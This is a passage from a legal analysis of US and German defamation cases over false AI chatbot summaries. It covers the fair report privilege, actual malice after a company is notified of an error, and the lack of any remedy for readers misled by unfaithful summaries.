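No court appears to have applied the fair report privilege to an AI summary. Judges had little opportunity to do so in the earlier lawsuits, because the privilege protects fair reports of official records and the accusations in those cases didn't appear in any. The Volokh Conspiracy counts Grybniak's suits as the eighth and ninth US lawsuits over AI defamation, and notes that claims of overstatement like his are common in ordinary cases against newspapers.

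Section 74 covers "any person, firm or corporation", so its wording would not exclude a chatbot company. Accurate AI summaries of public records also deserve the privilege for the same reason that accurate newspaper reports do. Most people will never read a court file, and an AI company that risked damages for repeating any false allegation in one would have to refuse to summarise lawsuits.

Whether the fair report privilege applies is less clear when the model never read the record. In Bufalino v. Associated Press (1982), the Second Circuit, applying Pennsylvania law, refused to let a news agency rely on official records that its reporter hadn't used. A New York court might disagree. But if it followed Bufalino, ChatGPT's summary of Riehl's pasted text could have the privilege, while an answer from memory might not, even if it was accurate. That distinction would be useful because it would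 reward companies for building systems that open the document first.

The tolerance for loose wording also needs some rethinking. Judges made allowances for reporters on deadline, but software can compare a sentence with a ruling in seconds. Courts still have good reason to forgive paraphrase and condensation, which every summary needs, but much less reason to forgive a product that fails to check whether a court decided something. Developers could label every statement about a legal case as an allegation, a finding or a settlement term, and check that label against the record.

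A faithful AI summary of the SEC's 2020 complaint could also mislead someone who reads it today, because it would leave out how the case ended. A newspaper story carries its publication date, but a chatbot's answer looks current, so it should at least give the date of the record and mention any later outcome the system can find.

### After someone reports the error

An AI company can plausibly deny knowing about a particular false answer until someone complains about it. Starbuck first contacted Google in December 2023 through a post on X, and an employee corresponded with him by email. His letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over date from 14 August or later.

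Under US law, actual malice has to exist in the minds of the people responsible for the publication. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) argues that continuing to publish statements after being notified that they are false might be enough, because the company's knowledge matters, not the AI's. Adams allowed the theory to proceed, but Starbuck still has to prove that the letters identified the same false statements and reached people who could have stopped them.

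Quinn Emanuel cautions that courts usually judge fault as of the time of publication. This helps a newspaper that learns of a mistake after printing it, but it may help a chatbot company less, because each new answer is arguably a new publication. An answer on 14 August came after both letters.

Google argued that the complaint didn't reveal what the letters said or explain how the company could have fixed the problem. The second objection is serious because a model is harder to correct than a newspaper article. It can repeat the same falsehood in different words when someone asks a slightly different question. Blocking every answer about Starbuck would stop the false statements, but also the accurate ones. Google has also said publicly that a creative user can get a chatbot to say something misleading, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second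 tech lawsuit*. If Starbuck's evidence was produced that way, his claim would be much weaker.

The errors about Grybniak should be easier to fix, because Google and X could compare their answers with a few public documents. He alleges that the answers continued after he told the companies about them. If New York law applies, that notice may matter a great deal, because the state requires proof of actual malice for much speech on matters of public interest. But if Grok had accurately reported only that the SEC accused him of fraud, Section 74 would generally protect that answer no matter how often he objected.

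*Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that the Regional Court of Munich held that Google can be liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to fraud. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the text (ASIS International, 2026).

### The reader has no claim

Defamation law protects the person a summary describes, but not a reader who makes a bad decision because they believed the summary.

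Suppose a chatbot had made the opposite mistake and said that a court had cleared Grybniak of fraud. That would be just as false, since the court left the question open. An investor who trusted the answer and lost money in Grybniak's next venture would have a real grievance but no defamation claim, and Grybniak would have no reason to complain. Similarly, Summary C of the invented filing makes the company look better than it is by leaving out the one-time settlement, so it harms only its readers.

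Many unfaithful summaries don't damage anyone's reputation. For example, a summary that gets a drug's dose wrong can hurt a patient without making the manufacturer look bad.

Readers can bring other claims, such as negligence, but American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for what readers do with wrong information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A court could treat an AI company differently because the company's own system writes the answers, while Putnam published a book that others had written.

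The claim in Walters also failed partly because Riehl, the only person who saw the accusation, checked it and didn't believe it. That result is sensible for a law about reputation, but it can't be a standard for summaries, because ChatGPT's account of the complaint would have been just as unfaithful if Riehl had believed it.
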